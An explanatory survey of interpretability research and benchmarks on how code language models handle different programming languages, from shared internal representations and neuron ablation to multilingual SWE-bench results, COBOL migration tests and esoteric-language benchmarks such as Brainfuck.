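Models trained mostly on English seem to pass through English-like internal states even when they work in other human languages. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a programming language with a similar role. They had Code Llama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate code among seven languages, and applied each model's final decoding step to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. When Code Llama translated a Java loop into Rust, words such as `range`,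 `until` and `interval` appeared in these layers, although none of them is a keyword in Java or Rust. Most of the words decoded from these layers were English. After English and the output language, C++ and C# contributed the most, but they also have some of the largest sets of keywords, so more words count as theirs.

The team also ran a retrieval test on 581 programs available in all seven languages. C# matched the other languages best, with the rest of the C family and Java close behind, and Python matched them poorly. However, the versions of each program shared variable names and often comments, so some of the matching may have depended on those instead of the logic.

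*Beyond Language Boundaries* also gave the C family a prominent place, but named Go as the centre. The team had GPT-4o write short samples of 21 language features, such as loops and class definitions, in 19 languages. A separate embedding model, whose job is to turn text into vectors, then represented each language. The languages fell into six families:

- C, C++, Java and Swift
- Rust, JavaScript, Dart, Go, Kotlin and PHP
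- Python, Visual Basic and AppleScript
- Ruby and Raku
- Fortran and Pascal
- Haskell and Scala

Go had the highest average similarity to the other languages, at 0.39, just ahead of Java at 0.38. These vectors come from an embedding model, which may represent code differently from a model that writes it.

As a practical test, the team had Qwen2.5-Coder-14B translate Python programs into another language through an intermediate one. Using Go as the intermediate language raised the success rate by 4.0 points on average, compared with 3.5 for C++ and 3.4 for Java. The test had 164 problems, so one problem is worth 0.6 points. The averages also favour Go because they include its translations into Java, where direct translation did worst and using Go gained over ten points. Java's average necessarily excludes that target. On the four target languages for which both were tested as intermediates,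 Java gained 4.1 points and Go gained 2.4.

Diera and colleagues revisited the question in three code models with 145 million to 7 billion parameters, using solutions to contest problems in 11 languages. They controlled for two confounds, anisotropy and program length. Anisotropy is the tendency of all a model's vectors to point in roughly the same direction, like the shared 10 in the example. Random pairs of programs had average similarities of 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the model and layer, so the team subtracted the average vector of all the programs. Length matters because an average over many tokens can behave differently from an average over few. Python solutions averaged about 280 characters and Rust solutions 1,700. In one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the correlation between a language's typical length and its similarity to English had a magnitude of 0.96. The team therefore compared only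 programs of 200 to 800 characters.

Anisotropy is probably the smaller problem for the C# result, because a direction common to all programs raises every similarity but mostly doesn't change the ranking. Length could still have distorted the result.

With both controls in place, no language was central in all three models. Python and Ruby were close together in all three, while C and C++ were a strong pair in only two. The team then tested each language as an intermediary. For PHP, for example, they fitted a rotation that moved vectors from other languages into PHP's part of the space, then checked whether solutions to the same problem could still be matched there. This test also used longer programs. The table gives each language's average rank as an intermediary, where 1 is best. A middling language would average 5 in the first column and 5.5 in the second.

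| Intermediary | Matching code with code | Matching English descriptions with code |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 4.36 | 4.84 |
| C++ | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| JavaScript | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Ruby | 4.55 | 2.43 |
| Java | 4.61 | 6.77 |
| Go | 4.81 | 6.83 |
| C | 5.01 | 6.51 |
| Kotlin | 5.02 | 6.08 |
| C# | 5.08 | 7.10 |
| Python | 5.90 | 3.23 |
| Rust | 6.97 | 8.09 |

Most of the languages perform about equally well when code is matched with code. C# is only average and Go is no better than C++, which counts against both earlier candidates for a central language. Python again matches poorly with other languages. It does well only when matched with English, where it comes second to Ruby. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain this, since Java has the most words in common with the problem descriptions but is among the languages furthest from English in the models. From these results, Diera and colleagues suggest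 that Python is special because it is close to English. A model that learns from Python may be learning to connect descriptions with code, which would be useful in any language.

The researchers chose the intermediaries and fitted the rotations themselves, so the test doesn't show that a model passes through Ruby or Python when it writes code.

### Changing the activations

Similar vectors could also be a by-product that the model never uses. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes too.

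Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for layers where equivalent programs have similar representations across languages but the details of grammar are hard to read off. These layers were in the middle of both models, at layers 8 to 15 in Llama. The details became easier to read off again towards the output, where the model has to produce valid code.

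They then looked for neurons, meaning single activations, that matter mainly for one language. They scored each neuron by its activation multiplied by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation would affect the model's loss. A neuron counted as Python's if its score in Python was at least 1.5 times its score in any other language. The team set such neurons to zero and measured pass@3 on HumanEval problems in five languages, three of which appear here:

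| Model | Neurons switched off | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 46.3% | 40.9% | 34.8% |
| | Python's | 7.9% | 9.2% | 26.8% |
| | Go's | 44.5% | 43.9% | 4.3% |
| | shared by all five languages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | as many as the shared ones, at random | 21.3% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | none | 76.8% | 98.2% | 71.3% |
| | Python's | 43.9% | 97.0% | 68.3% |
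| | Go's | 71.3% | 92.1% | 4.3% |
| | shared by all five languages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | as many as the shared ones, at random | 30.5% | 50.0% | 22.0% |

Switching off 315 neurons in Llama almost eliminated its ability to write Go but barely affected its Python. So some of what the model needs to write Go is separate from what it needs to write Python. That separate part may not include the algorithms, because a model that had lost only Go's syntax would fail the same tests.

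The zero scores are weaker evidence for shared neurons than they seem. Switching off the same number of neurons at random also reduced the models' performance by between half and three-quarters. Yin and colleagues tested the damaged models only on code, so the models may need the shared neurons to write any text, not just code.

The experiment also casts doubt on another claim about the C family. Kargaran and colleagues had found it hard to isolate neurons specific to C# or Java, and took this as a sign that these languages share most of their neurons with other languages. They had selected neurons by how often each one was active. When Yin and colleagues used that method to find Llama's Java neurons and switched them off, the model's Java score rose slightly, from 49.4% to 51.5%. When they selected the neurons by gradient instead, the Java score fell to 27.4%, while the Python and Go scores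 hardly changed. This suggests that Java has neurons of its own that the earlier method missed.

The most direct evidence that languages share something useful comes from a narrower task, type prediction. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, had StarCoderBase models fill in missing types in Python and TypeScript. They took cases the model got right and made edits that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming variables, until it got them wrong. In one Python file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the model's answer from `dict` to `Repository`, a type it had made up. They averaged the difference in activations between the original and edited versions, then added this average to the model's activations on new programs it was getting wrong. When the average came from the same language, this corrected up to 90% of the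 errors in Python and 75% in TypeScript for the 1-billion-parameter model. Averages from TypeScript also worked well in Python, and vice versa.

Here a change derived from one language improved the output in another, which similarity scores alone can't show. But Lucchetti and Guha think the edits had stopped the model from treating the task as type prediction. The added vector may therefore signal only something like "a type comes next", which is much less than a shared representation of what the program means. Python and TypeScript also both put types after a colon, and the model had trained on both.

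*Beyond Language* (2026) used a related technique, activation patching, to compare English with code. The researchers took the activations at the end of a passage of English reasoning, inserted them while the model was processing the same reasoning written as mathematics or code, and checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Across five models, the overlap was 65–73% for mathematics but only 16–22% for code. Code as a whole seems far from English prose, though Python may be closer to it than Rust is. Part of the gap may reflect the different tokens that code requires next, and the method is coarse because it replaces everything in a layer at once.

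### Similar representations without transfer

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both kinds of research. In the retrieval test by Kargaran and colleagues, programs in its later layers were closer to their own translations than to any other program about nine times in ten. Yet the model's gains from reinforcement learning failed to carry over, so similar representations are evidently not enough for transfer. The training may have mostly changed parts of the model that handle a particular language, which Kargaran and colleagues found mainly in the last few layers.

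More similarity might still help. Wu and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models on 312 new programs, each written in Go, PHP and Ruby, the three languages left out of fine-tuning. To allow for anisotropy, they subtracted the similarity between non-equivalent programs. In the made-up example, the two word counters would score only 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02. Fine-tuning on eight languages made equivalent programs more similar than fine-tuning on one, and fine-tuning on parallel programs made them more similar still. The difference was largest in the middle layers.

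Transfer from C++ improved in the same order, and Wu and colleagues hypothesise that the closer representations contributed to it. But the parallel programs could have increased similarity and transfer independently. To distinguish these explanations, the team would need to undo the added similarity in the trained model and see whether the transfer disappeared.

Yin and colleagues come somewhat closer to a test. They trained Llama to summarise Python and Java code, then trained it further on a small amount of Ruby, adjusting only the middle and later layers. Its Ruby summaries scored 16.2 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 14.8 after training on Ruby alone. When they applied the same two-stage training to a broader set of layers, the score was 14.7, so Python and Java brought no benefit. The choice of layers may therefore matter, but the differences are small, and writing a summary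 in English is an easier test of transfer than writing Ruby.

Researchers can do this kind of work only on models whose weights they have, which rules out the leading closed models. The largest model in these comparisons of programming languages, Qwen, has 32 billion parameters, and its results differ from those of the smaller Llama. Switching off the neurons associated with Python removed most of Llama's ability to handle JavaScript but barely affected Qwen's. The two models differ in training as well as size, so this doesn't show whether languages become more separate as models grow.

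## Tests in established languages, from Python puzzles to whole programs

Anyone who can use a model can test the programs it writes, so such tests also cover the leading closed models. Models have usually done better in Python than in other languages, sometimes by a very wide margin. How much of that margin is due to the language depends on how the test is designed.

One design is to give a model the same task in every language. If it can write a working calendar program in Python but not in Fortran, only the language has changed. The other design uses real tasks from software projects in each language. These are closer to programmers' daily work, but Python and Rust projects also differ in size, purpose and test quality, so a low score in Rust may only mean that the Rust tasks were harder.

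### Translated puzzles

MultiPL-E, from 2022, is an early benchmark of the same-task kind. It presents HumanEval's problems in 18 programming languages. Since HumanEval judges a program by running it, nobody has to write a model solution in each language. A translation program converts the first line of the function, the description and the tests. For the word-counting function shown earlier, a test in Python might be

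```python
assert count_distinct(["Sun", "sun", "moon"]) == 2
```

and the Java version would be

```java
assert Words.countDistinct(List.of("Sun", "sun", "moon")) == 2;
```

Some Python problems can't be translated well into other languages. In 2024 an American start-up adapted HumanEval to COBOL, a business language from the late 1950s, to create COBOLEval. According to Silicon's *Quel LLM pour coder en cobol ?*, the start-up could use only 146 of the 164 problems, partly because COBOL has no good equivalent of Python's dictionaries. COBOL programs also have to fix the length of every text and list in advance, so the benchmark limits them to 100 elements.

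GPT-4 solved 8.9% of the COBOL problems, and fewer than half of its programs compiled. Code Llama with 34 billion parameters solved 2.1%, although it had solved 48.8% of the full set in Python. The start-up's own model, a version of Code Llama specialised in COBOL, solved 10.3%, slightly more than GPT-4.

COBOL was difficult partly because the models wrote from top to bottom. A COBOL program must declare its variables in a separate section before using them, so the models had to guess which ones they would need. The start-up got around this by splitting up the task and having models fill in gaps. A coding agent can go back and add a declaration, so these scores may understate how much COBOL the models of 2024 knew.

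Some later models still showed large gaps between languages on translated puzzles. In a test published by HackerNoon, an individual developer gave five models the same coding problems in several languages. Four did significantly worse in Elixir, a language used mainly for web services, than in Python, by more than 13 percentage points. The exception was Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

Even a perfectly translated puzzle can favour Python. HumanEval's published solutions are in Python, so a model that has memorised them can repeat them in a Python test but has to translate them in a Julia test. Some of Python's lead on these benchmarks may therefore come from memorised answers.

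### Real issues in eight languages

SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, tests models on real maintenance work instead of puzzles. A model receives the code of an open-source Python project and an issue, such as a bug report, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The share of issues it fixes is its resolved rate.

In April 2025 a team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, extended SWE-bench to seven more languages in *Multi-SWE-bench*. They started with issues that human programmers had already fixed. For each issue they ran all the project's tests on the original code, again after adding the new tests, and a third time after also adding the human fix. They kept an issue only if the fix made at least one test pass that had not passed before and broke none. Then 68 experienced programmers checked whether the descriptions were clear and the tests adequate, which reduced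 2,456 issues to 1,632. For Python, the team used the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the original benchmark.

The team tested nine models with Agentless, which takes a model through a fixed series of steps, and with two agent systems, SWE-agent and OpenHands. These are the resolved rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model from Anthropic. The last column gives its Agentless score on Python, adjusted for difficulty as explained below.

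| Language | Agentless | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Python score with this language's mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 44.6% | 45.8% | 52.2% | 44.6% |
| Java | 14.1% | 23.4% | 21.9% | 34.8% |
| TypeScript | 3.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 37.9% |
| JavaScript | 2.0% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 19.8% |
| Go | 5.8% | 5.4% | 7.5% | 37.4% |
| Rust | 5.4% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 38.8% |
| C | 2.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 34.0% |
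| C++ | 3.1% | 11.6% | 14.7% | 33.9% |

These scores probably don't measure skill in each language. If they did, Claude would have been more than twenty times better at Python than at JavaScript, one of the most widely used languages, which is hard to believe. The gap has several other explanations.

The Python issues were easier. The annotators estimated how long each fix would take a programmer, and the team called an issue easy if it needed up to 15 minutes, medium if it needed up to an hour, and hard beyond that. Only 9% of the Python issues were hard, compared with 68% of the JavaScript ones. With Agentless, Claude resolved 64.4% of the easy Python issues, 35.6% of the medium ones and 11.1% of the hard ones. JavaScript had 10 easy issues, 105 medium and 241 hard. With that mix, Claude's Python score would have been

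(10 × 64.4 + 105 × 35.6 + 241 × 11.1) / 356 = 19.8%

The mix of difficulty therefore accounts for about 25 points of the 43-point gap between Python and JavaScript, but only about 10 of 31 points for Java and 7 of 39 for Go.

But three difficulty levels are too few for a precise adjustment. Human fixes for hard Python issues changed an average of 56 lines in two files, while those for hard TypeScript issues changed 807 lines in 26 or 27 files. The ByteDance team found that resolved rates fell sharply when a fix involved more than one file. In Java, fix size might explain most of the remaining gap. Claude resolved 33% of easy Java issues and 36% of medium Python issues, which needed fixes of about the same length. But there were only 27 easy Java issues, and similar fix sizes didn't bring similar results in JavaScript. Claude resolved under 4% of medium JavaScript issues, even though their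 fixes were about 16 lines long, compared with 14 for medium Python issues.

The tools were another handicap, because developers had designed all three for Python and the ByteDance team had to adapt them. OpenHands turned tabs into spaces when it printed a model's changes, so the changes could not be applied. This mattered especially in Go, which indents with tabs. Some SWE-agent commands crashed or never finished in some languages. Agentless originally ran tests to choose among candidate fixes, but the team left this stage out of the multilingual version because it would have been cumbersome to build for every language.

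Switching from Agentless to OpenHands nearly tripled Claude's score in Rust and raised its C++ score almost fivefold, though the model's knowledge of these languages was the same in both runs. Its Python score rose by only a sixth. The choice of tools could also remove Python's lead. With SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3 resolved 4.2% of the Python issues and 11.7% of the Java ones. However, none of the three sets of tools raised Claude above 8% in Go or JavaScript, so the choice among them can't explain the whole gap between Python and the other languages.

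The choice of projects may explain much of what is left. Of the 428 Go issues, 397 came from one project, GitHub's command-line tool. Three-quarters of the JavaScript issues came from Svelte, a framework for building websites, and almost two-thirds of the C issues came from the compiler for Pony, a little-known language. A model that struggles with that compiler gets a low score in C, however well it writes C elsewhere. The benchmark has too few projects in most languages to separate the difficulty of the language from that of the individual projects.

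SWE-bench Multilingual spreads its tasks more evenly across languages. Its developer explains on the SWE-bench website that agent systems often depended on Python-specific tools, and so had in effect been tuned to the Python benchmark. The new version has 300 tasks from 42 projects, with 42 to 44 tasks each in Go, Java, PHP, Ruby and Rust, 43 in JavaScript and TypeScript, which SWE-bench counts together, and only 30 in C and 12 in C++. A score of 50% on 43 tasks has a standard error of nearly eight percentage points, and a single C++ task changes the C++ score by more than eight. The benchmark is therefore better for measuring an agent's overall performance outside Python than for ranking the languages.

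More recent benchmarks don't rank languages consistently either. In LoLBench, from September 2026, the ranking changes with the metric. In the SWE-Trail results of November 2026, scores are above 70% for Rust and Java but near 37% for Go. Plenty of public code is available for training in both Rust and Go, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored about the same in the two with Agentless. The gap of over 30 points is therefore more likely to come from the tasks than from a shortage of Go training data.

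### One database in twenty languages

In October 2026, OpenAI again tested models on the same task in different languages, but with a whole program instead of a short function. Its benchmark, MultiLangBench, requires a model to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. TuttoTech's *OpenAI vuole aiutare le banche ad abbandonare COBOL* (2026) describes the method. The engine must be compatible with SQLite, a widely used open-source database. Each test supplies a starting database and a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and compares the engine's result with SQLite's.

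A query might select the names of all employees who earn more than a certain amount. To answer it, the engine has to break the query into its parts, find the right table, pick out the matching rows and return them in the right form. It also has to handle errors. The model has to add features to the engine without breaking earlier ones, and this requires far more of the programming language than writing a HumanEval function does. Because the tests compare only results, the same ones work for engines written in COBOL and Rust.

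IT之家, a Chinese technology site, gives scores before and after for the three languages that OpenAI singled out. They compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra:

| Language | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 languages | 26.8% | 87.4% | 60.6 |
| Visual Basic | 27.5% | 89.4% | 61.9 |
| Fortran | 21.4% | 83.5% | 62.1 |
| COBOL | 10.9% | 72.1% | 61.2 |

GPT-4 could solve only one in eleven short COBOL puzzles in 2024, but in 2026 GPT-6 Astra could write a COBOL database engine that passed almost three-quarters of the tests. It scored above 83% in each of the other 19 languages, according to TuttoTech.

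The gains were almost the same size in all three languages. COBOL was 15.9 points below the average with the older model and 15.3 points below it with the newer one, so its large gain barely narrowed the gap. Percentage points can mislead when scores approach 100%, but the odds of passing a test are less affected by that limit and show a similar pattern. They rose about 19-fold on average and in Fortran, 21-fold in COBOL and 22-fold in Visual Basic.

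A shortage of training data may not fully explain COBOL's remaining deficit. COBOL was designed to process fixed-length business records, while a database engine has to handle queries and text of any length. An expert COBOL programmer would also find it easier to write a database engine in Java. Testing every language on the same task removes differences between tasks, but the task may still suit some languages better than others.

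MultiLangBench also uses only one program across its 20 languages. A model that has learned more about how SQLite works will do better in all of them, and a mistake in reading the database file could make an engine in any of them fail nearly every test. The benchmark is therefore good for comparing languages within one model, but a rise in the average doesn't show an equal rise in general programming skill.

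### Where the gain came from

The jump in COBOL matters for the wider question only if its cause is known. It supports coverage if OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a large amount of new COBOL training, but it would be a striking case of transfer if Astra improved because of training in Python or Java.

OpenAI deliberately worked on COBOL. Feedback from developers and business customers guided the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs*. TuttoTech reports that OpenAI says such languages are hard because models have less code and documentation to train on. Little COBOL is public, mainly because the organisations that use it, such as banks and governments, rarely publish their programs. Together, these reports make some targeted training likely, but they don't describe what it consisted of. Customer feedback could also have led OpenAI to improve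 its tests or the way its agents work.

The scores fit an improvement common to all 20 languages better than an effort aimed only at a few old ones. If OpenAI had focused mainly on COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic, those three should have gained noticeably more than the average of the 20, but they gained only one or two points more. The common improvement could come from transfer, but it could equally come from training in all 20 languages at once. A company with OpenAI's resources could easily do that with an output-based reward like the one in *Agnostics*.

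Some of the gain may also be specific to this benchmark. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), an independent test, had models rewrite 30 working programs in other widely used languages. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47.2% of the hidden tests on average and GPT-6 Astra 67.5%. That gain of 20.3 points is large, but much smaller than the 61-point gain on MultiLangBench. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because models received the original program in Vals AI's test but had to start from scratch in OpenAI's.

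The choice of models also makes the gain look larger. Sol is OpenAI's middle tier and Astra its flagship, so the two models differ in tier as well as generation. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model of the new generation, averaged 40.3% at an estimated $0.77 per attempt, compared with $3.48 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna scored higher than Sol, but its score was closer to Sol's than to Astra's.

To separate coverage from transfer, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the same model, one with extra COBOL and one without, and compare their COBOL scores. A company has little reason to do this when its customers only want the better model.

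### Moving programs out of COBOL

Many organisations would rather replace their COBOL than have an AI write more of it. OpenAI's second test measures whether models can rewrite COBOL programs in C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust without changing what the programs do. Hidden tests compare the old and new programs' output byte by byte, and a migration counts as successful only if it passes every test.

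OpenAI's example of what can go wrong concerns rounding. COBOL typically stores money as a number with a fixed count of decimal places. Suppose a bank's program calculates interest of 1.5% like this:

```cobol
COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE * 0.015
```

If the balance is 123.80, the exact result is 1.857. If `INTEREST` has two decimal places, COBOL cuts off the extra digit and stores 1.85, or rounds to 1.86 if the programmer added the word `ROUNDED`. If a model rewrites the unrounded line in Python and rounds to the nearest cent, as most people would expect, the program runs without errors but pays a cent too much. This would happen in about half of all cases, so over a million payments the bank would overpay by about 5,000 in its own currency.

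The migrated program has to match the old one, even if rounding might be fairer to the customer, because other systems, contracts and years of accounts may depend on its results. Engadget mentions that a migration also has to preserve how the old program handles missing records. TuttoTech points out that in old systems the program may be the only remaining record of such a rule, since the documentation is often incomplete and the original developers may have left.

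With low reasoning effort, meaning little computation before answering, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 5.4% of the migrations. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 86.6% and cost 39% less. With high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 97.9%.

When a program must pass every test, a small improvement on each test can greatly increase the share of programs that pass. Suppose each program faces 50 tests. A model with a 95% chance of passing each one independently will pass all 50 only 7.7% of the time, but at 99.9% per test it will pass them all about 95% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, because one error in handling COBOL's arithmetic can break many of them at once. A model that learns a single rule about truncation could therefore go from failing most migrations to completing them. So the older model's 5.4% doesn't mean that it interpreted only a twentieth of the COBOL correctly.

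Vals AI's test supports this reading. Besides the 30 programs already mentioned, it contains 10 COBOL systems to rewrite in Java. The overall score weights all 40 programs equally, so the COBOL score can be worked out from the two published averages. For GPT-5.6 Sol it is

4 × 52.9 − 3 × 47.2 = 70.0%

The older model thus passed about 70% of the tests on COBOL programs, with partial credit counted. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also scored about 70%. Such different models are unlikely to be so equally skilled, so the test probably had a ceiling at that point, perhaps because some of its COBOL tasks were impossible to pass. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute the huge improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-6.1 Sol. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the test with one that uses revised tests.

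OpenAI has put the tests for MultiLangBench on GitHub, but it has not published the cases for the migration test, as Online Tech Tips' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.1 Sol shows dramatic improvements in legacy code migration including COBOL* (2026) notes. Outsiders therefore can't yet check the migration result for themselves. The programs may have been fairly small. On Vals AI's 120 migrations between modern languages, each with roughly 100 to 400 tests, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to pass every test for any migration, and it did so for six. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9% on OpenAI's migrations under an equally strict rule, which suggests that they were a good deal easier than Vals AI's. OpenAI says that production use still requires expert review and testing against a company's own rules.

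The migration test also measures a different skill from MultiLangBench, because the model has to understand COBOL, including its unusual rules, but writes in a modern language. Exame's *OpenAI avança nos códigos antigos que ainda movem bancos* (2026) notes that some ways of modernising an old system keep the COBOL instead of replacing it. A company that keeps its COBOL needs a model that can also write it.

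### What remains of Python's lead

Vals AI's main test is the best evidence on whether current models still favour Python over other popular languages. It starts with 30 open-source programs in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust and C++, and models rewrite each one in the other four languages. They work without internet access and never see the tests. A separate checker gives a score of zero to any submission that copies the original program's files, hard-codes the expected outputs or is in the wrong language. These are the shares of hidden tests passed, by the language in which the models had to write:

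| Model | Python | Java | Kotlin | Rust | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 79 models | 22.9% | 23.1% | 22.6% | 21.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.6% | 71.5% | 67.7% | 70.7% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.5% | 76.6% | 68.1% | 55.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 68.7% | 66.9% | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.4% | 69.8% | 67.0% | 60.7% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.5% | 55.7% | 62.6% | 56.8% | 60.8% |

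Average scores in the five languages were within 1.3 points of one another, with Java slightly ahead of Python. Python was the weakest language for both OpenAI models in the table and the strongest for Claude Fable 5. Models had only about 24 programs to write in each language, so a few unusual ones can shift a model's score by several points. Even GPT-6.1 Sol's 14-point difference between Python and Java may partly be chance.

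The tasks also differ slightly across languages. Each language's column leaves out the programs originally written in that language, since the task is to rewrite a program in a different one. If the original Python programs were unusually simple, leaving them out would lower the Python score slightly. More importantly, every model has a complete working program to follow, so the test measures how well it can express a known design in each language. A model could still be better at coming up with designs in Python.

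In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared to be three times better at Python than at Java and eight times better than at Rust, but each language had its own tasks and the tools had been developed for Python. When current models write largely the same programs in each language, Python has no consistent lead over the other four. Most of the earlier gap probably came from the tasks and the tools. However, models have improved greatly, and no one has run the 2025 models on Vals AI's tasks in the same way, so some of the gap may have been real and closed as models improved.

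Models can still do much worse in rarer languages. GPT-6 Astra scored 15 points below its MultiLangBench average in COBOL. The other 19 languages averaged about 88%, so even a perfect Python score would be only about 12 points above a typical language. Elixir trailed Python by more than that in the HackerNoon test, although that test used older models and short puzzles. The models seem to have an incomplete command of these rarer languages, as GPT-4 did when more than half of its COBOL programs failed to compile.

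Python can also keep an advantage that pass rates don't show. Wu and colleagues, for example, found that it used fewer tokens than OCaml. Code quality may vary as well. Vals AI had reviewers rate each program's readability and how well it followed the conventions of its language, but kept these ratings out of the main score. The models that passed the most tests didn't always write the best code.

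## Tests in languages that models have hardly seen

Models have seen some COBOL, even though it is rare. To test models on languages they have hardly seen, researchers take problems that the models already solve in Python and ask for the same programs in a language with very little public code. The model can already find the algorithm, so a failure must have something to do with the new language. Some of these tests use esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. Others use practical languages that are only a few years old, or that few people outside one profession use.

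### Eleven characters of Brainfuck

Brainfuck is the best-known esoteric language. A program works on a row of 30,000 cells, each holding a number, and can use only one cell at a time. Here is a complete program:

```brainfuck
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

| Characters | Effect |
|---|---|
| `,` | read one typed character and store its code number in the current cell |
| `>,` | move one cell to the right and do the same there |
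| `[<+>-]` | until this cell reaches zero, keep adding 1 to the cell on the left and taking 1 from this one |
| `<.` | move back to the left and print the character that has the resulting code number |

The program adds two numbers, but if a user types 5 and 7, it prints the letter `l`. It adds the characters' codes, 53 and 55, and gets 108, which is the code for `l`. To print 12, a program has to turn the characters into numbers, add them, work out the decimal digits of the sum and turn those back into characters. Brainfuck has no variables or functions, so the programmer has to remember what every cell contains and which cell the program has reached.

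### Low scores in March 2026

In March 2026, *EsoLang-Bench* reported tests of five models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot. The 80 problems come in four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. The models had to solve them in Brainfuck, the grid language Befunge-98, Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. In these languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest level, and the best score in any of them was about 11%, compared with about 100% in Python.

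Sharma and Chopra conclude on the *EsoLang-Bench* website that code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". In the conference abstract, they also argue that examples in the prompt mostly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average, which could easily be chance.

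The low scores don't establish that much, because these languages are hard by design as well as rare. Someone who had just read a Brainfuck manual would also write a sorting program far less reliably in Brainfuck than in Python, but that wouldn't show that they had only memorised Python. Most of the failed Brainfuck programs ran but printed the wrong output, so the models evidently knew the eight commands but lost track of the memory cells. Brainfuck also isn't especially obscure. A Brown University course assignment to find a language that AI can't already write warns students that there seems to be a fair amount of Brainfuck code around.

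The result for worked examples is also narrow, because every prompt already included the language's documentation and the experiment measured only what three examples added to it. Most models solved no more than a handful of the 80 problems in any language, so an improvement would be hard to detect. A 2025 workshop paper, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, tested models on four other esoteric languages and found that they could write some correct code when given documentation and a few examples, though far less than in common languages.

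### The same problems with room to experiment

Three months later, Sharma and colleagues gave the same problems to six coding agents, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in one session, keeping its files from one problem to the next. The only feedback after each submission was how many of the six hidden tests had passed.

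| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

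The rise since March may not be due to tools alone, because the models may have changed too. One version of *EsoLang-Bench* lists its best model as GPT-5.2 and another lists the same scores under GPT-5.4, so the two studies can't safely be treated as a before-and-after test of one model. Tools alone were also not enough for high scores. In March, the better of the two agents that could run their programs solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems. In June, Haiku and Kimi had the same tools as GPT-5.4 but still scored near zero in three of the four languages.

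Sharma and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping each model the same and varying the number of trial runs it was allowed per problem, from three to unlimited. As the limit rose, Opus solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku improved in neither. At least in these languages, then, only some models can learn from the results of their own programs during a session.

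Skill in ordinary programming is a poor predictor of which models can do this. Kimi K2.5 scored 83.9% on the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, against 84.1% for GPT-5.4, and was less than two points behind on SWE-bench Verified. In the esoteric languages, the gap was 88 points. The agents ran in different software, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because Opus and GPT-5.4 did about as well in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 when they ran in Kimi's software.

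Scores in Whitespace rose from 0% for every model in March to 100% for three agents in June. Many systems strip or merge spaces and tabs when they process text, so a model may be unable to print a Whitespace program even if it can work out the solution. An agent can avoid this problem by running a script that writes the characters to a file. Even Haiku, which solved only 5% of the problems in Brainfuck, solved 81% in Whitespace. The difficulty of printing the characters, rather than a poor understanding of the language, probably explains much of the original 0%.

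### Programs that write the program

Opus first tried to add two integers in Brainfuck by writing the code directly, but the 1,884-character program failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a Python program that printed 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed them all. Sharma and colleagues call this approach metaprogramming, and their instructions hadn't suggested it.

A minimal generator, far simpler than the agents' own, could start like this:

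```python
position = 0

def go(cell):
    global position
    steps = cell - position
    position = cell
    return ">" * steps + "<" * -steps

def add(source, target):
    return go(source) + "[-" + go(target) + "+" + go(source) + "]"
```

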